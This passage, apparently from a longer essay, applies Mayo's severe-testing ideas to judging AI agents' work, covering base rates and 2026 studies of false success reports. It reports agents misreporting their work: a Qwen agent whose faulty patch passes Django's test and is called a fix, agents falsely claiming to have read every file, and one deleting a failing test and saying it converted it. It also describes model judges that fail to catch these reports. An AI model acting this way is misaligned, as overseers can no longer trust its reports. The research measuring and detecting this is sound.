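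An agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the wrapper's write function so that every write also flushed the stream. It left the explicit flush broken and reported that it had fixed the problem. Django's official test for the repair replaces the stream's flush function with a stand-in that records calls. With the agent's patch, the test runs as follows:

1. The test writes "Working...". The patched write function flushes the stream, and the stand-in records a call.
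2. The test calls the wrapper's explicit flush. Nothing reaches the stream.
3. The test writes "OK", and the stand-in records another call.
4. The test passes, because the stand-in has recorded at least one call.

Gao traced where each call came from without changing the test. Both calls came from the writes. With Django's own fix, and with patches by another model, Devstral Small 2, one call came from the explicit flush.

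To expose the difference, Gao cleared the record after a write, called the explicit flush, and required the stream to flush before that call returned. The Qwen patch failed this test. It also causes an error on every write to an output object that supports writing but not flushing, and those writes worked before the patch.

| Version of the code | Official test | Explicit flush after reset | Output object without flush |
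|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fail | fail | works |
| Django's fix | pass | pass | works |
| Qwen patch | pass | fail | error |
| Devstral patches | pass | pass | works |

When a test always gives the same result for the same code, its severity against a particular faulty program is either 1 or 0. The official test has a severity of 1 against leaving the code unchanged, since the original code fails, but a severity of 0 against moving the flush into the write function. The Qwen and Devstral patches both turn the original's fail into a pass, as Django's fix does. Gao points out that no rule based only on these results can separate the good patch from the bad one. The pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence for one patch over the other.

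The test had another weakness, which was that it also counted flushes made during clean-up. Gao expected Django's fix to produce one flush, but the trace showed two. The extra one came when Python disposed of the wrapper, before the test looked at the record. When Gao removed the explicit flush from Django's fix, the test still passed. When Gao also bypassed the wrapper's write function and kept the wrapper in memory, the stand-in recorded no flush and the test failed. A patch that flushed only at disposal would therefore probably pass the official test too. A test can exclude flushes from earlier writes by clearing the record before the call, and flushes from later clean-up by requiring a flush before the call returns.

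The case involves one bug and one faulty patch, which the agent produced under two sets of instructions, so it doesn't show how common such passes are. A test aimed at one failure also can't replace the official test. A Devstral patch for a different bug, in the testing tool pytest, passed Gao's targeted test but failed the official one.

### Tasks with many requirements

Most tasks have several requirements, and the agent has done the task only if it has met them all. Suppose each requirement has its own check, which fails with probability at least s when the agent has not met that requirement, whatever else it has done. The work passes overall only if every check passes.

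If the agent misses a requirement, the work can pass overall only if the check for that requirement wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most 1 − s. The severity of the overall pass is therefore at least s, however many requirements there are and whether or not the checks are independent. With ten checks and an s of 0.95, work that misses a requirement passes at most 5% of the time.

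More checks mean more chances to reject good work. If each of ten checks passes good work 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten pass it only about 90% of the time. With fifty checks, this drops to about 61%.

The guarantee also requires a check for every requirement, including the requirement to change nothing else. Another of Gao's cases concerns the part of Django that watches source files and reports changes. A Devstral patch stopped this file watcher from listing the same file twice, and it passed both checks the agent had been told to satisfy. But the patched watcher reported neither of two changes in a schedule of file changes that Gao constructed. It also failed a separate official test on the name of a background thread. Correcting the name made that test pass but did not restore the missing reports. Registering each file when the watcher first saw it restored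 the reports, but the thread test still failed. Passing any one of these checks is no evidence that the program meets the other requirements.

The probability that an agent met every requirement of a task cannot exceed the probability that it met the least certain one. This may seem to conflict with high severity for the whole task. If ten requirements each have a 95% probability of being met, the probability that the agent met all ten is between 50% and 95%. It is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the requirements are independent. An agent that gets nine requirements right will often get the tenth right too, which would put the figure above 60%.

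Bandyopadhyay, Brittan and Taper use this rule against Mayo's account in *Belief, Evidence, and Uncertainty*. Mayo proposes to test large theories by severely testing their parts. They object that each added part makes the whole theory less probable, so a theory could become less credible as more of its parts passed severe tests. In a preprint of his paper, Rubin replies that this objection treats severity as a matter of likelihoods. He argues that if severity rests on error probabilities, requiring more passes increases it by making a false theory less likely to survive.

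Adding requirements does not always increase severity, though Rubin is right that a claim's severity and its probability can move in different directions. Suppose an agent meets nine requirements and misses a tenth. Nine checks pass correctly, and only the check on the missed requirement can catch the failure. The severity of the test against this failure is therefore the severity of that one check, whether there are ten requirements or a hundred. It is higher only if the agent misses several requirements at once or if several checks can detect the same failure.

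The objection by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues is right about probability. An evaluator who is 95% sure that each of ten requirements is met should not be 95% sure that the whole task was done correctly. But the severity of at least 0.95 is a claim about how often bad work would pass, and it can be correct even when the probability that the whole task was done correctly is only 60%. Calculating that probability from severity also requires a base rate.

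Bandyopadhyay returns to the problem in his review of Mayo's 2018 book. Mayo describes a "drag-down" effect, in which a conclusion is less secure than the parts it depends on, and a "lift-off", in which independent tests converge and make the conclusion more secure than any one of them would alone. Bandyopadhyay complains that she does not say when to expect each. Mayo's post in reply discusses long-run error rates but does not address this question.

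Whether combining checks makes a conclusion about an agent's work more or less reliable depends on what the checks examine. Mayo's three scales all measured the same thing, so all three would have had to be wrong to mislead her. The shop could similarly look for the customer's $60 in both its payment record and her bank statement. If each check would fail to detect a missing refund 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both would fail only 1% of the time, which is a lift-off. There is a drag-down if one check covers the amount and another covers the account, because neither makes up for the other's mistakes and the evaluator has two ways to be wrong about the refund.

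## Whether a severe pass makes success probable

When a pass has a severity of 0.95, the check would have failed the work 95% of the time if the agent had not done the task. The probability that the agent did the task may not be 95%, because it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of tasks of this kind that the agent actually completes. Psychologists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. The philosopher Colin Howson argued in *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997) that Mayo's rule of inference is unsound, using a counterexample that depends on the base rate.

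### Howson's counterexample

*Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) presents the objection with an invented disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it is wrong for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. A doctor tests someone picked at random, and the result is positive.

Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 who don't have it, 4,995 also test positive. Only 95 of the 5,090 people with positive results, about 1.9%, are ill. People asked questions like this often answer 95%.

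Yet the result seems to meet both of Mayo's conditions. It agrees with the claim that the person is ill, and a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time. Dethier sets out Howson's argument in four premises:

1. Classical statistics, the tradition on which Mayo builds, recommends a hypothesis test for deciding whether this person has the disease.
2. If so, it recommends believing that the person has the disease, because a positive result would otherwise be improbable.
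3. The probability that the person has the disease is about 2%.
4. A theory that recommends believing something so improbable is unsound.

A more severe test does not remove the problem. If the test wrongly flagged only one healthy person in 1,000, a positive result would have a severity of 0.999, but the person would still be slightly more likely to be healthy than ill. For a disease that affects one person in 100,000, the probability of illness would be about 1%. Everyone in the debate accepts this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether a severe tester has to believe that the person is ill.

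### The replies from Mayo and Spanos

Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, answers that Neyman and Pearson developed their tests for situations where nobody knows how often the hypothesis is true. For most scientific hypotheses, such a frequency would not make sense, because there is no population of universes to sample. She says the error statistician can also use the frequency when it is known and the claim concerns a random draw. This contradicts premise 1.

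Howson had anticipated this reply and argued that the disease claim meets the conditions for a severe test whether or not the test was meant for such claims. Dethier compares this argument to calling first-order logic unsound because of what it implies about strings of symbols that are not formulas. He sides with Mayo on this point because the founders of classical statistics and modern textbooks also separate the two kinds of problem.

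Mayo also denies premise 2. In her example, a screening procedure gives an abnormal reading for practically every woman with breast cancer and for 1% of women with no breast disease. Benign conditions may often produce an abnormal reading too, so the reading is poor evidence of cancer. The weaker claim that the woman has some breast disease does pass severely. Mayo grants that Howson could repeat his argument against this claim if breast disease were rare enough. She replies that his reasoning would then lead us to call every woman healthy, whatever her reading. She cites a *Newsweek* report that 2.5% of women in their forties with abnormal mammograms turned out to have breast cancer, and says that Howson's view would not have warranted the follow-up that found these cancers.

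That last step doesn't follow, because a laboratory can report that cancer is improbable and still recommend a follow-up. A 2.5% chance of cancer can justify another scan, since missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan.

Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, gives the stricter reply that "Joan has the disease" describes an event and so is not a statistical hypothesis. If a doctor picked Joan at random, the 2% follows from figures already known, and nobody has learned anything about the disease or the test. If Joan asked for the test, she is not a random draw, and the population's figures may not apply to her. Spanos adds that a statistical test's error probabilities depend on the sample size, while a medical test has fixed error rates and Joan is a sample of one.

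This protects severe testing from the counterexample but would also exclude claims about a single refund. Mayo leaves more room for such claims in *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997). She replaces "Mary is ready for college" with the statistical hypothesis that Mary, a student, had a probability of 1 of passing the admissions test, and "Mary is not ready" with the hypothesis that this probability was 0.05. An evaluator can treat a refund the same way, using β and α as the two probabilities.

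An evaluator who applies severity to a single pass has to accept Howson's example as relevant. A claim can pass with a severity of 0.95 and still have a 2% probability of being true, so severity alone is not enough reason to believe it.

Spanos also describes a hypothesis he would accept, about the share of people with positive results who have the disease. For the shop, an equivalent claim would be "more than 95% of the refunds that pass this check are correct". Suppose an auditor picks 59 passed refunds at random and finds them all correct. If only 95% of passed refunds were correct, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05, so the claim has passed with a severity of about 0.95. The shop can learn this without estimating α, β or the base rate, but the result applies only while the agent and its work stay much the same.

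### A student from Fewready Town

Mayo and the philosopher Peter Achinstein have debated an example about a student called Isaac, who scores very high on a set of tests. A student who is ready for college would almost certainly score this high, and one who isn't would have a 5% chance of doing so. Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where one student in 1,000 is ready. The probability that he is ready is therefore about 2%, by nearly the same arithmetic as in the disease example.

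A student drawn at random from the town has a 0.001 probability of being ready. In her blog post *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2012), Mayo denies that Isaac, the student who happened to be drawn, therefore has that probability. His own probability would have to reflect the genetic and environmental factors that determine whether he is ready, and she says she has no idea how to compute it.

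Mayo (2016), in *TragiComedy hour*, finds the same step in criticisms of statistical tests, where critics assume that half the null hypotheses in a pool are true and then assign each one a probability of 0.5. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, argue that figures calculated from such a pool are irrelevant to evaluating statistical tests. That criticism has less force when the pool consists of a shop's refunds, because an auditor can count the correct ones, which nobody can do for the true hypotheses in a science.

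Achinstein grants that the step would be a fallacy if the probabilities were frequencies. But he means epistemic probability, which concerns how reasonable it is to believe a claim. He thinks 0.001 is the right starting point if all anyone knows is that Isaac was drawn at random from Fewready.

Mayo answers that this starting point has unacceptable consequences. Isaac would probably be unready whatever he scored, so he could not use the test to show that he is ready. If he had come from a town where half the students were ready, the same scores would make him about 95% likely to be ready. Students from Fewready would need higher scores to count as equally well prepared. She adds that someone who called every student in Fewready unready would rarely be wrong, but would not have tested anyone.

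Dethier finds the example troubling for Bayesians, who use probabilities to represent degrees of belief and update them on evidence. In the United States, a person's address is a good proxy for race, so it is disturbing if information about Isaac's neighbours can outweigh his own results. But Dethier does not think it settles the matter. Bayesians who regard their theory as a logic will reply that a bad starting probability leads to a bad conclusion, just as a false premise does in a deductive argument, and a strict subjectivist doesn't have to start from the town's rate.

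Tom Passin, a commenter on the blog post, pointed out that Isaac probably took the test because he believed he was ready, so he is a poor example of a random draw. Bayes' rule still applies, but the relevant base rate would be the share of students who are ready among those in Fewready who choose to take the test.

Mayo's argument appeals partly because it seems unfair to judge Isaac by his neighbours. Refunds aren't owed fairness, so a shop can judge one partly by the agent's earlier refunds. But her other point does apply to refunds. If the agent's record is so poor that a refund would be too doubtful to accept even after passing a check, the shop has little reason to run that check on its own and needs a more severe check or a better agent.

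### Whether a severe pass is a reason to believe

Achinstein raises another objection in his contribution to *Induction and Severe Testing* (Mayo and Spanos, 2010). He agrees with Mayo that whether something counts as evidence is an objective, empirical matter, but he doesn't see how passing a severe test gives anyone a good reason to believe a claim if she won't say how probable the claim is. This objection doesn't depend on Isaac or on accusing Mayo of a fallacy.

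In Dethier's reconstruction, the argument starts from the facts that classical methods supply only error probabilities and that these can differ greatly from posterior probabilities, the probabilities of claims given the evidence. It then adds the disputed premise that posterior probabilities are what people care about. Mayo replies that scientists want to know how well a test has probed a hypothesis.

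Dethier defends her with a lottery example. John decides to throw away his ticket if more than 10,000 have been sold. If they have, his belief that he has lost is almost certainly true, but he would believe the same if he held the winning ticket. Many philosophers deny that John knows he has lost, because knowledge requires beliefs that track the truth. Dethier argues that error probabilities measure this tracking. They therefore measure something necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and Achinstein's premise needs a defence that nobody has given.

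The lottery shows that people want more than a high probability, but probability still matters. When the shop decides whether to close the customer's ticket, it needs to know the probability that the refund was correct. If it is 2%, the ticket should stay open, however severe the check was. Achinstein is right about decisions of this kind. But if the shop accepts refunds only because the agent usually gets them right, it is in John's position and would accept a wrong refund just as readily.

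### Runs from a stream with a known base rate

If an evaluator draws a run at random from a benchmark, or from a stream of similar jobs, and knows how often the agent completes such tasks, Mayo and Bayesians both accept the use of Bayes' rule and do the same calculation. For Mayo, the result is the success rate among runs drawn this way that pass the test. A Bayesian also treats it as the probability that this particular run succeeded.

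The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (β ÷ α)

The odds before the check come from the base rate. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, also gives the equivalent formula for probabilities. With p for the base rate, the probability that the task was done after a pass is

pβ ÷ (pβ + (1 − p)α)

A check with β = 0.95 and α = 0.05 passes 95% of the tasks an agent completes and 5% of those it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 19. If the agent completes 5% of its tasks, it completes 100 out of 2,000, and 95 of those pass. Another 95 pass out of the 1,900 it doesn't complete. A pass with a severity of 0.95 therefore raises the odds of success from 1:19 to 1:1, which leaves success no more likely than failure. If the agent completes half its tasks, a pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%.

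The table also includes a weaker check, with β still at 0.95 but α at 0.50.

| Base rate | After a pass with severity 0.95 | After a pass with severity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 32% |
| 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 80% | 99% | 88% |

The probability of success matches the severity of 0.95 only in the row for a base rate of 50%, and only because this check makes both kinds of error equally often. Success is more probable when an agent that completes 80% of its tasks passes the weaker check than when an agent that completes 20% passes the stronger one. But most of the confidence in the first agent comes from its record, since the weaker check raises the probability only from 80% to 88%.

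The shop's error check, with a ratio of 1.27, raises the probability even less, from 80% to about 84%. In TeamBench, only 28% of the submissions with a valid verdict were good, and approval raised the probability to only 43%, so most of the approved work was bad.

The base rate also affects what a failed check means. A fail multiplies the odds of success by (1 − β) ÷ (1 − α), which is 1 ÷ 19 for the stronger check. If an agent completes 95% of its tasks, the odds that it completed a given task are 19 to 1 before the check and 1 to 1 after a fail. Half of the runs that fail the check were therefore successful, so a developer who wants to fix the agent should first confirm that the work is bad.

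Aksu shows that the likelihood ratios of several checks multiply if their errors are independent on both good work and bad work. Two passes on checks with a ratio of 19 multiply the odds by 361. For the agent that completes 5% of its tasks, this raises the probability of success to 95%. Reaching 95% would take ten passes on checks with a ratio of 1.9, about what the TeamBench verifiers achieved. Ten language models are unlikely to make independent errors, because many will misread the same requirement in the same way. If a second check always makes the same errors as the first, its pass leaves the odds unchanged.

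These calculations need a base rate measured independently of the check. A benchmark's published pass rate is unsuitable because it includes wrong passes. The run must also be a random draw from the runs that the base rate covers. If the shop looks at a refund because the customer has complained, the agent's overall record probably overstates the chance that the refund succeeded. The same problem arises if Joan asked for the test because she felt ill.

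### New tasks and the choice of comparison class

When an agent takes on a new task, the evaluator has to decide which earlier tasks to compare it with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It also arises in Mayo's screening example, because a woman belongs to many groups, such as those defined by age, diet or genetic background, and these groups have different rates of breast cancer.

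Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 earlier refunds, and its check has a likelihood ratio of 19. The lamp refund belongs to all three of these invented classes:

| Comparison class | Correct refunds | Base rate | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refunds | 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 99% |
| Customers with an old account on their profile | 20 of 40 | 50% | 95% |
| Customers with an old account who return one item from a larger order | 1 of 5 | 20% | 83% |

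The last class is the most similar to the lamp refund, but five cases are too few to give a reliable rate. A 95% confidence interval for its base rate runs from below 1% to about 72%. Over that range, the probability of success after a pass ranges from 9% to 98%. The class of all refunds gives a precise rate, but it includes many orders where the agent had only one account to choose from. A new version of the agent, or a change to the refund tool, could make all three rates out of date.

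Neither Bayes' rule nor severity determines which reference class to use. In a comment on her blog post, Mayo warns that different classes give very different answers, especially when someone chooses the class after seeing the result. An evaluator can reduce that risk by choosing the class before running the check.

The evaluator may not need an exact base rate. With a likelihood ratio of 19, a pass makes success at least 90% probable whenever the base rate is 32% or higher. People who disagree about whether the base rate is 50% or 80% can still agree to accept the refund. If some of them think it could be 10%, they need a more severe check or more records.

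For a new task, severity is easier to state than the probability of success, because it doesn't require a base rate. If the check fails 95% of refunds to old accounts, a pass has a severity of 0.95 against that mistake, however often the agent makes it. An average severity over all failures is less secure, because the mix of failures may also vary between comparison classes.

A commenter on *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* asked how severity applies to two patients, Alisa and Bob, who get the same result on the same tuberculosis test. Tuberculosis is common where Alisa comes from and rare where Bob comes from. Mayo brought up the reference class problem, and the commenter complained of not getting a straight answer. If the test has only two outcomes and the same error rates in both populations, severity is the same for both patients, but Alisa is more likely to be infected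 if both results are positive.

Two agents can likewise pass the same check with the same severity even if one usually completes such tasks and the other rarely does. The shop needs the posterior probability of success to decide whether to close a customer's ticket, and the severity and true pass rate to decide whether the check tests the work well enough to keep using.

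## The agent's statement that the task is done, and judges who rely on it

Anyone who accepts an agent's success report is using it as a check on the work. The shop's message check worked the same way, and its severity was 0 because the agent announced a refund after every run. Real agents sometimes admit failure, and several studies from 2026 recorded enough about failed runs to estimate how often.

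### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, covering eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by searching for key phrases. "Successfully" or "you're all set" marked a claim of success, while "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human marked an admission of failure. Messages with both kinds of marker, or neither, counted as unclear. A human reader agreed with the sorting on 91.5% of a sample of 200 clear messages.

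| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear | Severity of a success report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 0.38 to 0.55 |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 0.44 to 0.64 |

The severity is a range because an unclear message may or may not lead the customer to think the task is done. In the airline and retail domains, agents that failed were more likely to claim success than to admit failure.

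Telecom is very different. The simulated customer can see whether the phone works, so it may object immediately to a false announcement. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the benchmark's only domain of this kind and had just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks may also differ from the others in ways that make it easier for the agent to admit failure.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between models. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but when it falsely claimed success, it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

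AppWorld allows a cleaner measurement because nobody has to interpret a closing message. Its agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and a program separately tests the state of the apps. Advani used 8,190 published runs by four agent designs. Two of the designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so their status has a severity of 0.

The other two designs used both values. Advani's counts imply this table for the runs that ended with a status:

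| | Agent wrote "success" | Agent wrote "fail" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 589 | 0 | 589 |
| Task not done | 1,425 | 454 | 1,879 |

Agents claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs (α = 0.758), so a "success" status has a severity of 0.24. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and it raises the probability that the task was done only from 24% to 29%. Every "fail" status was correct. Another 1,042 runs of these two designs ended without a status. If all of those failed, α would drop to 0.49, but the base rate of completed tasks would also drop, and the probability after a "success" would still be 29%.

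When agents failed, they claimed success more often on easier tasks, in 88% of failed runs at the lowest difficulty level and 70% at the highest. All the AppWorld runs used models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so the severity of 0.24 is a poor guide to current agents. But if an agent program always writes "success", its report has a severity of 0 whichever model it uses.

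### Claims to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested twelve newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. The files in each task fit within the amount of text the models can take in at once, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. An agent could therefore read everything or mention what it had left out.

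A program searched each trajectory for lines that occur in only one file. It counted a file as read if even one such line appeared in a tool result, a rule that favours the agent. A model judge then compared the agent's final reply and brief with the program's list of files.

Of 1,140 runs, 774 (67.9%) missed at least one file entirely. The agents described these incomplete reviews as follows:

| What the agent told the user | Incomplete reviews | Share |
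|---|---|---|
| It had read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It had left something out | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two rows, which together make up 80.4%, misleading. An explicit claim of full coverage has a severity of 0.47, but the severity is only 0.20 for a reader who assumes that a review is complete unless the agent mentions a gap. The difference matters when comparing models. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 59% and disclosed the gap in the rest.

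Agents made 775 explicit claims of full coverage but read from every file in only 366 runs, so at most 47% of those claims could have been true.

Agents that skipped files missed more defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four in each task, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. Some of this difference may come from differences between the tasks, because the comparison pools all five. Agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned the reader.

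An agent may also read a file without checking it. In a follow-up, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file containing a faulty proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The program would have counted the file as read, and a claim to have read it would have been true.

A second experiment shows how success reports can become more reliable while becoming less severe. Six of the models repeated the tasks under an instruction that forbade passing work to subagents (agents they start themselves) and under another that required it.

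| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Read from every file | 258 of 600 (43%) | 405 of 600 (68%) |
| Misleading, among incomplete reviews | 276 of 342 (81%) | 183 of 195 (94%) |
| Severity of a report that mentions no gap | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Probability that such a review is complete | 48% | 69% |

The last row assumes that no complete review mentioned a gap. With subagents, a report of a complete review was more likely to be true because agents finished more reviews. But the report was an even weaker test, because agents that still fell short almost never reported the gap. A user who sees that reports are usually right might conclude that the agent has become more honest, when it is only finishing more reviews.

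These rates come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. An agent asked to rename one file will probably give a false report far less often.

### Reports in everyday coding work

Studies of real use avoid that selection, though they rarely have a hidden answer to compare with the report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used SWE-chat, a dataset of coding sessions shared by consenting developers. They sampled 435 work reports and compared the claims in each with the agent's earlier messages and tool results. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted those records or went beyond what the records established. They found at least one unfaithful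 claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported an observation, attributed a result to the wrong object or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. A few claims had more than one of these faults.

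Many of the false claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health result came from the previous version. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally run it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung at the next attempt. The test had a severity of 0 against any fault that appears only in the real program. It gave the agent good evidence that the plugin would start with the stand-in, but almost none that it would start in the real program.

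The research organisation Transluce found a much lower rate. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) reports severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. A model judge applied a written rubric to each session and counted overselling as severe if it was flagrant, meaning blatant and persistent or malicious, or if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into live use. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

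The 37% and the 1.8% come from the same dataset and can both be right. Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim, including an agent's report that a list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it had grown to 10. Zhang counted only severe cases and designed the rubric to avoid false alarms. The units also differ, because Yang and colleagues selected one full report per session and left out sessions without a suitable one. The 37% is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to read agents' reports critically, while the 1.8% is closer to the rate of incidents that would need an investigation.

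Both studies include sessions in which the agent completed the task, so neither figure is a false pass rate. A low rate of false reports in everyday use may therefore mean that the agent is competent, honest or both.

Users may also find false reports hard to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct in Reddit posts. In 10.3% of them, the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, and the user learned only later that it had left one unchanged.

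Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of failure, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. The failures that people considered more serious were generally those they expected to be harder to notice, including misreported actions. These ratings describe expectations, so they do not show how often users miss a false report. The extra work that follows when users find one is better documented. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 turns and under 6 minutes.

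### Why model judges miss false success

Companies that run many agents cannot read every trajectory, so they often ask another language model to judge the work. This helps only if the judge can recognise a false success report. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on runs from τ²-bench. Each judge read a trajectory, decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence. Advani converted that confidence into a suspicion score.

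The measure of each judge's performance was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A judge's α and β depend on the suspicion threshold for rejecting a run, but AUROC summarises the judge's performance over all thresholds.

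When the judges saw the whole trajectory, the best scored 0.58 and two did slightly worse than guessing. Advani tried removing the closing message, removing everything the agent had written, adding a checklist, and asking the judge to go through the trajectory step by step. No combination scored above 0.64. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's specification of the task, including the expected actions, and the best scored 0.63.

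Advani argues that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, suspicion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for closing messages that claimed success than for those that admitted failure, whether or not the run had succeeded. In a small experiment that supports this explanation, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of failed runs to claim success, leaving every tool call unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs.

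But confident language can be only part of the explanation. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and removing all the agent's words, which left just the customer's requests and the tool results, gave 0.61. The judges could still barely distinguish real successes from false ones. A refund to the wrong account produces much the same tool result as a refund to the right one, so a judge has to work out which account was correct, and these models seem to have done that badly.

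Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, but that score is weak evidence of whether judges can recognise failure. The AppWorld test contained 100 false successes, 100 admitted failures and no real successes, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was always no. A judge that confidently answered no all 200 times would have scored only 0.5.

A small classifier based on simple word statistics did better than the judges on τ²-bench. Trained on runs with known outcomes, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, so the classifier had partly learned the vocabulary of each domain.

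Advani adds that when each flagged a tenth of its runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of its runs.

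### Judges that compare the report with the record

The five judges in Advani's study are no longer among the strongest models. Newer ones may be harder to mislead, but they can still be misled, since some of TeamBench's verifiers simply repeated the executor's claim to have finished. The question the judge is asked may matter as much as the model, because checking whether a particular claim agrees with a particular tool result is a narrower job than assessing the whole run to decide whether the task succeeded.

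Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, to address the narrower question. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the trajectory, guided by the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Their percentages correspond to the following counts, where a claim "passes" if the judge raises no alarm.

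| | Unfaithful claims passed (α) | Faithful claims passed (β) | Severity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 195 of 484 (0.40) | 1,794 of 1,872 (0.96) | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| FaithDetector | 63 of 484 (0.13) | 1,830 of 1,872 (0.98) | 0.87 | 7.5 |

About one claim in five was unfaithful, so a reader who trusted a claim without checking would have been right 79% of the time. Among the claims that FaithDetector passed, 97% were faithful. The detector was sometimes too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a particular file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although that command normally creates it.

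These results are much better than Advani's, but the difference could come from either the newer model or the narrower question. The tests also used different standards of truth. Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful only if a human could establish the problem from the records, so the records always contained the evidence. They acknowledge that their annotations and the detector may share some errors.

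A judge of this kind tests whether the report is faithful to the trajectory, not whether the task was done. Suppose the shop's agent sends $60 to the customer's old account and reports that it has refunded $60 to that account. The report should pass because the trajectory supports it, but the refund went to the wrong account. An evaluator still has to look at the payment record to check the refund itself.

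OverclaimBench divides the work in a similar way. A program first determines which files the agent read, and the model judge decides only whether the agent's report matches that finding. The judge therefore doesn't have to infer the facts from the report it is judging.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small open models while they worked as agents. It detected reports that overstated completion better than the strongest model judge they tried, by an average of 0.086 in AUROC. When the classifier signalled a risk, the system asked the agent to compare its progress with the evidence it had obtained, which reduced false completion reports by 40.6% on average. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model do not usually have. Many of the test tasks were also deliberately impossible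 to complete as instructed.

### When a success report deserves more trust

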